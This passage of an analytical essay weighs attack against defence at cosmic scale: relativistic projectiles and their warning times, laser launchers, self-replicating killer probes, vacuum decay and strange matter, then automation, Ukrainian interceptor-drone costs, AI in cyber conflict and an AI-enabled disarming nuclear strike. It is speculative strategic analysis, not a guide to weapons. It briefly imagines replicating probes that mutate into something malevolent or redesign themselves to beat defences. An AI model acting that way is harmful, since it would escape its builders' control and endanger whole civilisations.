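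| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Mass carrying 3 × 10²³ J | Warning from 4.2 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3c | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ J (1 megaton) | 69,000 tonnes | 9.8 years |
| 0.5c | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J (3.3 megatons) | 22,000 tonnes | 4.2 years |
| 0.9c | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ J (28 megatons) | 2,600 tonnes | about 6 months |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J (130 megatons) | 550 tonnes | 15 days |

The figure for 0.3c agrees with *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), a plan for launching small probes with lasers. A cube of iron weighing 2,600 tonnes would be about 7 metres on a side. To match its energy at 0.9c, an asteroid moving at 20 kilometres a second would need about 600 million times the mass.

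A projectile near light speed may not do the same damage as an asteroid with equal energy. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), nobody has studied how even a dust grain hits a surface at such speeds, because no accelerator can make one go that fast. Each atom in the grain would have far more energy than the bonds that hold solids together, so the grain would behave more like a drop of plasma than a bullet. A large projectile might behave similarly, releasing more of its energy as heat and radiation and throwing up less rock than an asteroid would. Its effect on the climate might then be quite different.

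The projectile also has to survive the journey. At such speeds, the thin gas between the stars hits it as a stream of radiation. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) puts the energy of each oncoming hydrogen atom at 100 million electronvolts or more when the projectile exceeds half the speed of light, and suggests a magnetic shield against the gas. Dust would still batter the front. A lump of iron could probably survive that, but the sensors and engines that steer it are more delicate.

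### Warning time

Light from the launch takes d/c to cross a distance d, while a projectile moving at a fraction β of the speed of light takes d/(βc). The difference is the longest warning a defender can get:

warning time = (d/c) × (1/β − 1)

If the distance is in light years, the warning time is in years. A projectile launched from 4.2 light years away gives about 6 months of warning at 0.9c and 15 days at 0.99c. An attacker can shorten the warning this way without putting more energy into the impact, because a faster projectile can be lighter. From Andromeda at 0.9c, the warning is about 280,000 years. Millidge and Wiblin both give 250,000, which is a tenth of the 2.5 million years that light takes.

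The formula assumes that the defender sees the launch. If the defender first detects the projectile by light that left it one light hour away, that light took an hour to arrive. The projectile covered nine-tenths of the distance in that hour, which leaves 400 seconds before impact. The anonymous critic gives about 4,000 seconds, the full flight time from that distance, and elsewhere describes such a projectile as arriving years before its own light, which is impossible.

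Millidge suggests that attackers could hide a projectile by keeping it cold and dark. Interstellar gas would make this difficult. Even gas with only one atom per ten cubic centimetres would heat the front of a projectile travelling at 0.9c with about 12 kilowatts per square metre, roughly nine times full sunlight. A projectile giving off a few hundred kilowatts of heat would still be very faint from light years away, so a defender might see it only late in its flight. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) proposes looking for background radiation that such objects scatter as they pass. The method is better suited to objects much closer to the speed of light than 0.9c, because they scatter the radiation more strongly.

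A projectile gives some warning, but it can correct its aim in flight. As it approaches, light from the target reaches it with less delay, so its information about the target is more recent. At 0.9c, an unguided projectile from the nearest star would need an average speed accurate to about one part in a million to arrive when Earth is in its path. A projectile with sensors and engines can compensate for such errors on the way and follow a target that moves, though a defender can use the months of warning to push it off course.

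### What an attacker would have to build

The most plausible launcher is a large laser that pushes the projectile by shining on a reflective sail. *Relativistic Spacecraft Propelled by Directed Energy* (2017) shows that this becomes harder as the projectile gets faster and more distant, because the beam widens until much of it misses the sail, and the projectile's motion away from the laser reduces the energy of the light that does arrive. *Relativistic Light Sails* (2017) also stresses that diffraction widens the beam even when the laser is aimed perfectly.

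A 2,600-tonne projectile accelerating at the rate of a falling object on Earth would need about two years and 1.25 light years to reach 0.9c. The laser array would have to be about 1,450 kilometres wide to keep its beam on a sail 10 kilometres in radius over that distance. It would fire for nine months, and its power would have to rise from about 4 × 10¹⁵ to 7 × 10¹⁶ watts, or from 200 to almost 4,000 times humanity's present power use. These figures are minimums because they leave out the mass of the sail, the heat it must withstand, and the energy lost in making the laser light.

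Such a slow launch would also lengthen the warning from the nearest star to about 13 months, counted from when the projectile begins to move. Faster acceleration would shorten the warning but take more power. Millidge thinks the general activity of a type III civilisation could hide a launch, and that may be true of a galaxy. An attacker at a neighbouring star would find it harder to hide one, because light that missed the sail would continue roughly towards the target, where instruments spread around the planetary system might detect it.

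The launcher could also serve as a beam weapon. It would emit about 4 × 10²³ joules in nine months, and directing all of that at Earth would be like making the Sun about a tenth brighter for the same period. The projectile carries three-quarters of that energy and releases it in an instant, so an attacker whose laser is too weak to ruin a planet directly can use a projectile to accumulate energy before striking.

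No present industry comes close to producing the energy needed for the 2,600-tonne projectile. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) uses China's Three Gorges Dam, with a capacity of 22.5 gigawatts, as a yardstick. If all of the dam's output went into a one-kilogram probe for 100 seconds, the probe would reach 0.7 per cent of the speed of light. The dam would need about 420,000 years to supply the projectile's energy.

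A type I civilisation could supply enough energy to launch a planet-destroying projectile. All the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide that energy in about 26 days with perfect equipment, or in about nine months at 10 per cent efficiency. The energy would therefore be available well before the type II stage at which Stone expects offence to dominate, though at first a launch would take up a large share of a whole society's power.

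Neighbours might not recognise the launcher as a weapon while its owners were building it, because the same equipment could launch peaceful spacecraft. Millidge points out that a civilisation would also want much the same lasers to send power between its own stars. Once the launcher was finished, its owners could use it against a planet without building anything more.

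## Weapons that spread by themselves

An attacker who uses beams or projectiles has to supply the energy to destroy each planet. Each 2,600-tonne projectile takes as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 26 days, so a million of them would take about 71,000 years' worth of that sunlight. People living on a million worlds could reasonably feel safe from such a weapon, but not from one that spread by itself. The attacker would then supply only the energy to start it, and extra settlements would increase the time it needed but not the energy the attacker had to supply.

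In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone sorts threats by how far they reach. Nuclear war and asteroid impacts threaten one planet, while exploding stars and interstellar lasers threaten a few star systems. Ten threats might end a civilisation that fills a galaxy: self-replicating machines, strange matter, vacuum decay, the decay of subatomic particles, time travel, changes to the laws of physics, interactions with other universes, social collapse, superintelligent AI and hostile aliens. Stone suspects that the full list is more than twice as long. Most of these threats are very speculative, and AI and aliens are included largely because they could use the other weapons. Self-replicating machines, vacuum decay and strange matter are the clearest examples of weapons that a single builder might release and that would then spread by themselves.

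### How a self-replicating probe would work

The physicist Frank Tipler brought self-replicating probes into the debate about alien life in 1980. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), he asked what would happen if each probe could study a new system and build another probe there. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* recounts Carl Sagan and William Newman's reply that any society able to build such machines would realise that doing so was suicidal. That might restrain a careful government, but Stross's scenario requires only one builder to go ahead anyway.

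Cooper's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* describes Stross's scenario. Somebody builds a probe that can repair and copy itself. It travels to a star with plenty of planetary material and turns the planets into a swarm of solar-powered computers. The swarm searches nearby stars for signs of life, such as oxygen or artificial radio signals. If it finds any, it fires a laser powered by its own star's entire output. Stross called the builders "griefers", a word for players who spoil online games for others. Stone thinks a wish to end suffering across the galaxy is a more likely motive.

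Cooper writes that the beam could destroy an Earth-sized planet in less than an hour. The beam could kill the planet's inhabitants in that time, but it could not shatter the planet itself. In an hour the Sun emits enough energy to boil Earth's oceans more than 300 times over, but less than 1 per cent of the energy needed to break Earth apart.

Unlike a projectile, a probe has to stop before it can copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what stopping would require for probes sent to other galaxies. They assumed that a launcher at home would supply the initial speed, so each probe would carry only the fuel for slowing down. The table shows the launch masses for probes carrying a 30-gram replicator (the part that copies itself). It also shows how long the Sun would take to power launches to every reachable galaxy if collectors turned a third of its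 light into useful energy and half of that energy went into the probes.

| Speed | Rocket used to stop | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 0.8c | fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
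| 0.99c | antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The 30-gram figure is extrapolated from nature, where an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak. The 500-tonne figure, nearly 17 million times larger, comes from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. Nobody has built a replicator of either size. Journeys within one galaxy would be much easier because they do not need such high speeds. By the same rocket equation, a fusion rocket that could slow a 500-tonne replicator from a tenth of the speed of light to a stop would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, including the replicator.

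After landing, the replicator would set out solar panels and start to mine. In Armstrong and Sandberg's example, it starts on Mercury with one square kilometre of panels and takes five years to turn rock into working collectors in orbit. On their assumptions, each square kilometre of collectors powers the mining of enough metal for several hundred more in that time, and the machines finish dismantling the planet after 31 years. The swarm of collectors could power a laser like the one in Stross's scenario. It could also launch the next generation of probes, so the attacker would not need separate industries for fighting and spreading.

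### How fast the probes could spread

If every probe keeps copying itself, 37 doublings turn one probe into about 137 billion (2³⁷), and one more doubling exceeds the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars. Freitas's design would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. At that rate, 37 doublings would take 18,500 years. The material for all those 500-tonne machines, excluding their fuel, would fit in an asteroid about 40 kilometres across. Crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million years, so travel time limits the probes' spread much more than copying time does.

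Copying adds little to the time probes need to cross the galaxy only if they do most of it in a few places and fly a long way between them. Suppose each probe travels ten light years to the next star in 100 years, then spends 500 years making copies there. Copying then takes up five-sixths of the time, and the probes need about six million years to cross the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this delay by having each swarm launch probes to a huge number of stars almost at once, so that the probes reach nearly every star in two or three generations. With the efficiencies they assume, the Sun could power the launch of a 500-tonne replicator and its fusion rocket to every star in the Milky Way in about a month.

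Six million years is short compared with the galaxy's age of about ten billion years, but very long for the potential victims. Those living 50,000 light years from the builder who saw the launch would have 450,000 years to prepare for probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light.

### Whether a machine can copy all of itself

Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, complains that most accounts cover the hardest part in one phrase, saying only that the probe mines local material and builds a copy. Refiners on Earth use gravity, water and air to concentrate ores, and an asteroid has almost none of these. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which are themselves made in furnaces. A NASA study from 1980 assumed that a factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own components and import the rest. The imported parts include computer chips, precision bearings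 and sensors, and Marinko suspects that making these may be the entire problem. He accepts that a self-replicating probe is physically possible.

Probes can keep doubling without limit only if they can make every part of themselves. A probe that cannot make chips can carry a supply of them, but chips for ten copies will yield only ten copies, however its descendants divide them. Even if probes can make 96 per cent of themselves, the supply of missing parts fixes the size of the fleet, and the attacker must again pay for each target.

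Readers of the article replied that asteroids and comets contain plenty of carbon compounds and that a spinning probe could supply its own gravity. They also pointed out that living things already copy themselves completely. However, every known organism needs liquid water. Another reader suggested large factories that travel from star to star and build simpler probes that cannot copy themselves. This system would spread more slowly, but only the factories would have to copy themselves completely.

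Ageing is a further obstacle. Marinko points out that engineers have almost no experience of machines that run for more than about 50 years. Long flights would keep the number of generations small, but some machines would have to survive hundreds of thousands of years in space. Flights of ten light years would be easier to survive, but crossing the galaxy that way would take 10,000 generations. If one copy in a hundred had a fatal fault, about 69 per cent of the lines of descent would still work after 37 generations, but practically none would after 10,000.

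A probe could prevent most errors in its stored instructions by checking each copy against a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole program. A well-designed 256-bit checksum would miss random damage only about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. Faults in the machinery are harder to catch because worn instruments may fail to detect badly made parts. Most faults would cripple the weapon, but Stone quotes a warning that badly programmed probes might mutate into something malevolent. In that case, a peaceful project could produce the weapon by accident.

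### Probes against a defended system

Stone cannot conceive of any defence against a probe that observes the defences it faces and redesigns itself to defeat them, using weapons as advanced as interstellar lasers. A fixed design would eventually meet a defence that worked against every copy, but an adaptive probe could then try something else.

A checksum that rejects every change would also reject improvements, so an adaptive probe has to give up some of its protection against copying errors. The builder could lock the probe's goals and let only its weapons change, but would need to be sure that no redesign could interfere with the lock. Defenders can also redesign their equipment, and they can study wreckage from failed attacks and use the factories they already have.

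If the defenders have a billion times as much machinery as a newly landed probe, the probe needs 30 doublings to catch up, even if the defenders build nothing in the meantime. That would take 15,000 years at the speed of Freitas's design, but less than 20 years at the rate Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury. An unnamed reader of the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that heat from the factories would also reveal the probe. The reader advised delaying the attackers, since defenders can usually rebuild faster than reinforcements arrive from another star. The defence therefore depends on finding a probe within the first few years or decades after it lands.

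A settled system would probably still have plenty of rock for an intruder to use. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a swarm that captures most of a star's light would use less than 0.1 per cent of the mass of the star's planets. The swarm would leave very little sunlight, however, so the intruder would have to gather fusion fuel instead. Slow fuel gathering is the main reason Freitas's probe takes 500 years to copy itself.

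These replies are much weaker against the weapon in Stross's scenario because it does not have to land among its victims. It can settle around an empty star, build its swarm without interference, and fire from there. Even defenders with a large industry at home would be exposed if nobody was watching the neighbouring stars. Occupying the empty stars, even with small automated stations, would deny the attacker these bases.

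Armstrong and Sandberg expect whoever expands first to have a large advantage for this reason. They suggest that a civilisation might send "police probes" everywhere to stop anyone else from building in secret, and those probes would be as easy to spread as the weapon. Defence then seems to dominate for whoever arrives first. A civilisation that appeared later, with hostile probes already at every nearby star, would have little hope. Armstrong and Sandberg count Earth's survival as evidence against such probes, because probes that were easy enough to put everywhere would probably have found us.

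Hanson doubted that Stross's galaxy of silent killers would be stable. He expected some of the machines to switch eventually to rapid growth in a region they seemed to control, and once they had grown enough, their rivals would be unable to stop them. The machines would still kill their victims, but his objection makes the scenario a less convincing explanation of why we see no signs of other civilisations.

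### Vacuum decay

Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, rather as water can be liquid or ice. If a state with lower energy exists, a small bubble of it might form and grow. The bubble's wall costs energy in proportion to its area, while its interior releases energy in proportion to its volume. Ignoring gravity, a bubble of radius R has an energy of:

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

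Here σ is the wall's energy per unit area, and ε is the energy released per unit volume. The total energy rises until R = 2σ/ε and then falls, so a smaller bubble shrinks and a larger one keeps growing. The growing bubble's wall soon moves at nearly the speed of light, so nobody in its path would see it coming.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York, some people feared that it might start such a bubble. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, answered with evidence from cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly cross space. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei had already happened, without disaster, in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached Earth. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so they put the chance that it would cause a disaster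 below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The collider was to use gold, which is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and for gold they gave a limit of 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Their printed formula gives a limit about 30 times higher when it includes the greater mass of gold nuclei, but that is still negligible.

Physicists discovered the Higgs boson at the European laboratory CERN in 2012. Its measured mass, together with that of the top quark, suggests that a state of lower energy than the present vacuum may exist. This conclusion assumes that the known equations still hold at energies far higher than any experiment has reached, and an undiscovered particle could overturn it. The same equations imply that the present vacuum should last immensely longer than the age of the universe if nobody disturbs it.

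Any argument from survival is weakened by the fact that people can only live in places no bubble has reached, so they would find an intact past even if bubbles were common. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to get round this by using the date Earth formed. If disasters destroy regions of space at a constant rate, with an average wait of τ, the share of regions that survive to time t is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is longer than 1.1 billion years. They then assumed that natural events were at least a thousand times as likely as accelerators to trigger a disaster, and put the risk from accelerators at no more than 10⁻¹² a year.

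The physicist Adrian Kent objected to both figures. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he pointed out that asteroids and hostile robots destroy planets only after they have formed. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a young planet and an old one face the same danger over any given period, so the rate cannot be inferred from Earth's formation date. The objection is right for most disasters, but a bubble of new vacuum would also prevent planets from forming later, so the first figure may still hold for vacuum decay. The revised paper thanks Kent for spotting loopholes and relies on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. Kent also noted that under more cautious assumptions the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten, which would raise the accelerator limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He did not find even 10⁻¹² reassuring when the loss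 would include all future generations.

### Strange matter

Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. It may exist inside neutron stars, where the pressure is enormous. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might have less energy than ordinary matter even without that pressure. Ordinary nuclei would still survive, because many of their quarks would have to turn into strange quarks at the same moment, and changing only a few raises the energy.

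A small lump of strange matter, or strangelet, could then convert the nuclei it absorbed and keep growing. For a collider to start this process, Jaffe and colleagues say that four things must be true:

- Strange matter is stable without outside pressure. They consider this unlikely but not impossible.
- Very small lumps last long enough to matter, although surface effects tend to make small lumps unstable.
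- A collision can produce such a lump, which they compare unfavourably with production at lower energies.
- The lump has a negative charge. A positive one would repel nuclei and so could not grow, and they call a negative charge extremely unlikely.

They also looked for evidence on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays. Iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* examined how strangelets with unusual properties might escape such limits, but accepted that the theoretical arguments against them still held. A second safety review, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, conceded that someone can always invent a special hypothesis that defeats the evidence. RHIC began operating in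 2000 without disaster.

Stone supposes that a converted planet would scatter strangelets, which would convert other planets. This process would spread more slowly than light, so astronomers should be able to see its effects before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom note that it would leave growing dark regions in the sky. They also cite the many stars more than ten billion years old as evidence that such processes are rare. Observations like these cannot show that vacuum decay is rare, because the light from a destroyed star would arrive together with the bubble that destroyed it.

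### Deliberate attempts

These limits come from events that nature repeats, and a deliberate attacker would look for something that nature does not do. Uranium lay in Earth's rocks for more than four billion years without exploding like a bomb, but in August 1945 a uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Such a bomb requires a purity and arrangement that rocks do not produce by chance. Tegmark and Bostrom warn that their limits do not generally apply to disasters that depend on human technology. The limits cover accelerators only as long as nature produces equivalent events more often than accelerators do.

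Cosmic rays still provide some evidence about vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues report that collisions between protons at energies above 10⁸ teraelectronvolts, about seven million times the energy of those in today's largest collider, have happened often enough to count as safe. But a collision puts its energy into a few particles, whereas starting a growing bubble requires a field to change in step throughout a small region. Physicists generally expect collisions to be a poor way of causing that change. Their failure to start a bubble is therefore only weak evidence about a machine designed to do so, and nobody knows whether such a machine is possible.

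Strange matter leaves an attacker fewer options. Advanced engineers might overcome the difficulty of production and make lumps large enough to avoid the instability of small ones. But they could not change whether strange matter is stable or what charge its most stable form has. If it is unstable even in large lumps, or if its most stable form is positively charged, it could not convert a planet.

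Stone's estimates for the three weapons are personal guesses. The last column multiplies the two figures.

| Weapon | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if somebody started it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |

If the three possibilities are independent, these numbers imply about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the weapons is possible and would be fatal. The result depends heavily on the estimate for self-replicating machines, which Marinko's doubts about complete copying and the advantages of established defenders both suggest should be lower. Fifty per cent is a defensible guess for the chance that a lower-energy vacuum exists, but it is on the high side for the chance that somebody could trigger the change. The estimate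 for strange matter also looks high, because a dangerous kind would have to be stable, which is unlikely, and have a particular charge, which is extremely unlikely.

Stone claims more broadly that destruction outpaces defence at the limits of technology, because there is always a more powerful weapon. One reader replied that two civilisations at those limits would know the same physics, so neither could surprise the other with a better design. This answers the adaptive probe well, because the probe has nothing left to invent once technology has stopped improving. The contest would then depend on resources and position, and established defenders may have the advantage in both.

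Stone answered the reader with the example of vacuum decay, which no amount of knowledge would stop once it had begun. The expansion of the universe would carry very distant galaxies out of reach of the bubble of decay, but nobody in the galaxy where it began could escape. If vacuum decay can be triggered, defences at the target are useless, and people can protect themselves only by preventing anyone from triggering it.

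## What full automation changes for attack and defence

The argument for offence dominance relies on automation arming small groups and letting them attack repeatedly. But defenders can buy the same machines, so automation's effect on the balance depends on which side gains more from them.

Full automation has four effects, and they do not all help the same side. An attack takes less labour, no soldier can refuse an order, decisions come faster, and skill becomes easy to copy.

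### Labour and obedience

Automation may save the defender more labour than it saves the attacker, because a defender has to staff radars and interceptors day and night, while an attacker needs crews only during an attack. Zachary Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that defensive machines are also likely to be cheaper, because they do not need to move and can be designed for ground the defender already knows. Militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mostly for defence, such as sea mines and the automatic guns that protect warships against missiles.

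However, saving labour also lowers the minimum an attacker needs. If a weapon that used to take 10,000 people now takes ten, a large state only saves money, but a group of ten gains a chance it didn't have before. Attackers would still have to pay for materials. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke judged that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because making enough of them would be harder and more expensive than using existing weapons of mass destruction. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions.

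Replacing soldiers with machines that cannot refuse orders helps attackers much more than defenders, because people are more willing to defend their homes than to massacre civilians. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup it was supposed to support collapsed within days. Obedient machines remove this check on attackers and give defenders little except troops who never run away. The check matters most for weapons that only a fanatic would use, because a fanatic without machines has to find many people who agree.

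Defenders may be able to make the attacker's machines malfunction. Kallenborn notes that stickers on a stop sign have fooled self-driving cars, and that in an extreme case interference could make autonomous weapons fire on their own side. He thinks this may favour defenders because they have more control over the surroundings where the machines must operate. Defenders would have much less opportunity to interfere with a projectile or probe that spends years in empty space before reaching them.

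### Speed and copied skill

Against a fast weapon, faster decisions help the defender more than the attacker, because the defender has less time to act. If the defender spots a relativistic projectile late, only minutes may remain before impact. A government could hardly meet in that time, but a computer could track the projectile and launch interceptors. The attacker chose the target years earlier and gains almost nothing from deciding a minute sooner.

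Between rivals on the same planet, speed can instead help the attacker, because a surprise strike may be over before the victim's leaders understand the first reports. The leaders can respond faster by letting machines decide, but then a machine may act on a false alarm.

Once a machine can do an expert's work, a thousand copies can do it for little more than the cost of running them. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that this matters most for weapons that are hard to get because they require expertise, not material. By that test, a relativistic projectile would remain out of reach for small groups, because expertise cannot supply the energy it has to carry. A self-replicating probe is more worrying, because its builder needs a very good design but might have to launch only one.

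Defenders can copy skill too, and a remedy that one settlement finds could protect all the others. But the same knowledge often helps both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up attack, and cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and may gain more. Defenders are better placed in software, where a fix can spread as fast as an attack if people install it.

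### When both sides spend more

Automation will probably increase the number of weapons and tools on both sides together. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* examines what such growth does when neither side outspends the other. One of their models concerns software flaws. A program has N flaws that nobody has found. The attacker and the defender search at random with efforts A and D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. For efforts up to N, the attacker can expect to end up with:

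usable flaws = A × (N − D)/N

A is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and (N − D)/N is the share of them the defender missed. The table applies the formula to a program with ten flaws. The last column gives the cost ratio, so values above one favour the defender.

| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker matches it | Attacker's effort needed for one usable flaw | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
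| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | no effort is enough | none |

When both sides spend little on searching for flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once both spend a lot, the defender has fixed nearly all the flaws, and the attacker keeps finding ones that have already been fixed.

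Armies on a border behave similarly. Suppose there are ten places to cross, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any of them, and no more than one unit can usefully fight at each. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if each side has one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With three units each, 1.2 get through, and with five each, none do.

Defenders benefit from this pattern only if they can eventually cover every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can do so, because interceptors sometimes miss and large numbers of them would get in one another's way. If D interceptors face A missiles, each interceptor stops its missile with probability P, and each missile that gets past them hits with probability Q, the expected number of hits is:

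hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a missile, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten interceptors against ten missiles let two through on average, while 100 against 100 let 20 through. More spending by both sides therefore helps the attacker, however much they already spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure that this applies to drone swarms, because drones can hover and fight several opponents in turn. A large enough swarm might fill the air around whatever it protects.

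Defending a planet seems closer to the missile case, and with planet-destroying weapons a single hit may be too many. To keep the expected number of hits below one in a hundred, the defender in this example needs five interceptors per missile against ten missiles, and six per missile against a hundred. That is affordable if an interceptor costs less than a sixth as much as the weapon it stops. The calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently. Copying software makes interceptors cheaper, but if they all run the same software, one flaw could make them all miss.

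### Drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly the costs of attack and defence can change. According to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026), Russia's Shahed attack drones cost as little as 35,000 dollars each. One Patriot interceptor missile costs more than 3 million dollars, so a defender who uses Patriots against Shaheds spends about 85 dollars for every dollar the attacker spends.

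In 2025 Ukraine began mass-producing small interceptor drones for 3,000 to 5,000 dollars each. In February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, about one for every four sorties. Even if every sortie used up an interceptor, the interceptors cost about 13,000 to 21,000 dollars for each drone destroyed. That is less than the price of a Shahed, although some of the destroyed drones were other types.

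This change came mainly from cheap mass production, which the attacker can also use. Full automation had little to do with it. Pilots still steer most of the interceptors by hand, and a Ukrainian commander told Military Times that the AI features sometimes do not work and that he wanted better radar most of all.

Russia has since sent more jet-powered Shaheds, which give the defence less time. In October 2026 Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of ordinary Shaheds but only 66 per cent of the jets, according to Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026). For 22 to 28 November, UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives 77 per cent for the jets and 91 per cent for all other drones. Both sets of figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, which is not a neutral source, but the rise suggests that the defence was adapting within weeks.

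Intercepting a drone costs more than the price of the interceptor. Delo.ua gives a hypothetical case in which destroying 100 jet-powered Shaheds takes 200 interceptors at 10,000 dollars each, plus 400,000 dollars for radar, crews and upkeep. Destroying each Shahed then costs 24,000 dollars, more than twice the price of an interceptor.

The attacker cares about the total cost of landing one drone. If the defence stops 89 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, Russia must launch about nine to land one, at a cost of around 320,000 dollars. This is still worthwhile if that one does 2 million dollars of damage. The drones that fail also use up interceptors and tire the crews. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* describes Russia as willing to lose more than 75 per cent of its drones to overwhelm the defences gradually. Ukraine also faces ballistic missiles, which its cheap drones cannot stop. On 7 November 2026 it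 shot down only 4 of 36, and President Zelensky linked the result to a shortage of Patriot interceptors.

Interceptor drones have made it much cheaper to defend against ordinary Shaheds, but they have not made Ukraine safe. A country can survive if its defences stop nine drones in ten, but a planet probably could not survive with a similar success rate against weapons that could each end its civilisation. A defence that stops each weapon 91 per cent of the time has only a 39 per cent chance of stopping all of them in an attack by ten.

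### Attack and repair in software

Machines can already do some of the work of attacking and defending software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which computers found, exploited and repaired flaws without human help. The security expert Bruce Schneier has suggested that such tools will eventually find and repair every flaw in a given program. This would put defenders in the last row of the table above if they repaired flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

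Attackers might gain more than defenders before that point. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because it repairs the flaws it finds.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a less hopeful model, which compares what each side gains from one more unit of investment in AI. Attackers can use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to erode the defender's AI. When the defender has no AI, there is nothing to erode, and the defender may gain more from the next unit than the attacker does. As the defender invests, the attacker gains more from each unit, so the defender's early advantage can disappear. The model does not predict who wins, because that also depends on costs and on how each side responds to the other.

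Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that a repaired flaw stays repaired, while the model in *The Adversarial Discount* treats the defence itself as a target. The second assumption seems to fit an automated planetary defence better, because such a defence would depend on software to detect threats and steer interceptors.

There is also no agreed way to tell which side is ahead today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that some analysts infer from defenders' higher spending that attackers have the advantage, but that attacks can be expensive too and estimates of the costs vary widely.

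Defenders benefit only from tools they use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the hopeful result for high spending assumes that organisations do spend. Some leading technology companies have begun to invest in AI for defence, but an attacker can instead target a hospital that has not updated its computers for years. Space settlements could be just as unevenly defended, and the weakest might be the easiest place for an attacker to seize a launcher or hide a probe.

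### A disarming nuclear strike

If a state could destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once and intercept the rest, it would no longer have to fear retaliation. pimpale's essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI could make this feasible for the United States or China in the mid-2030s. Success would give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all other actors.

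Most nuclear weapons are easy to find in peacetime because they sit in silos, garrisons, ports and airfields, with only a few submarines hidden at sea. Some missiles could arrive in less than ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need 15 minutes or more to assess the warning and order a reply. In this argument, AI would help the attacker by making satellites, sensors and interceptors much cheaper to develop and build. The attacker would use these to find the submarines and stop any missile that survived the strike.

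Stopping the surviving missiles looks like the hardest part. By the essay's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for this, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If it fired four at each of ten surviving warheads, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one warhead got through. A single missile submarine can carry several times that many warheads. The defence described in the essay therefore relies on thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

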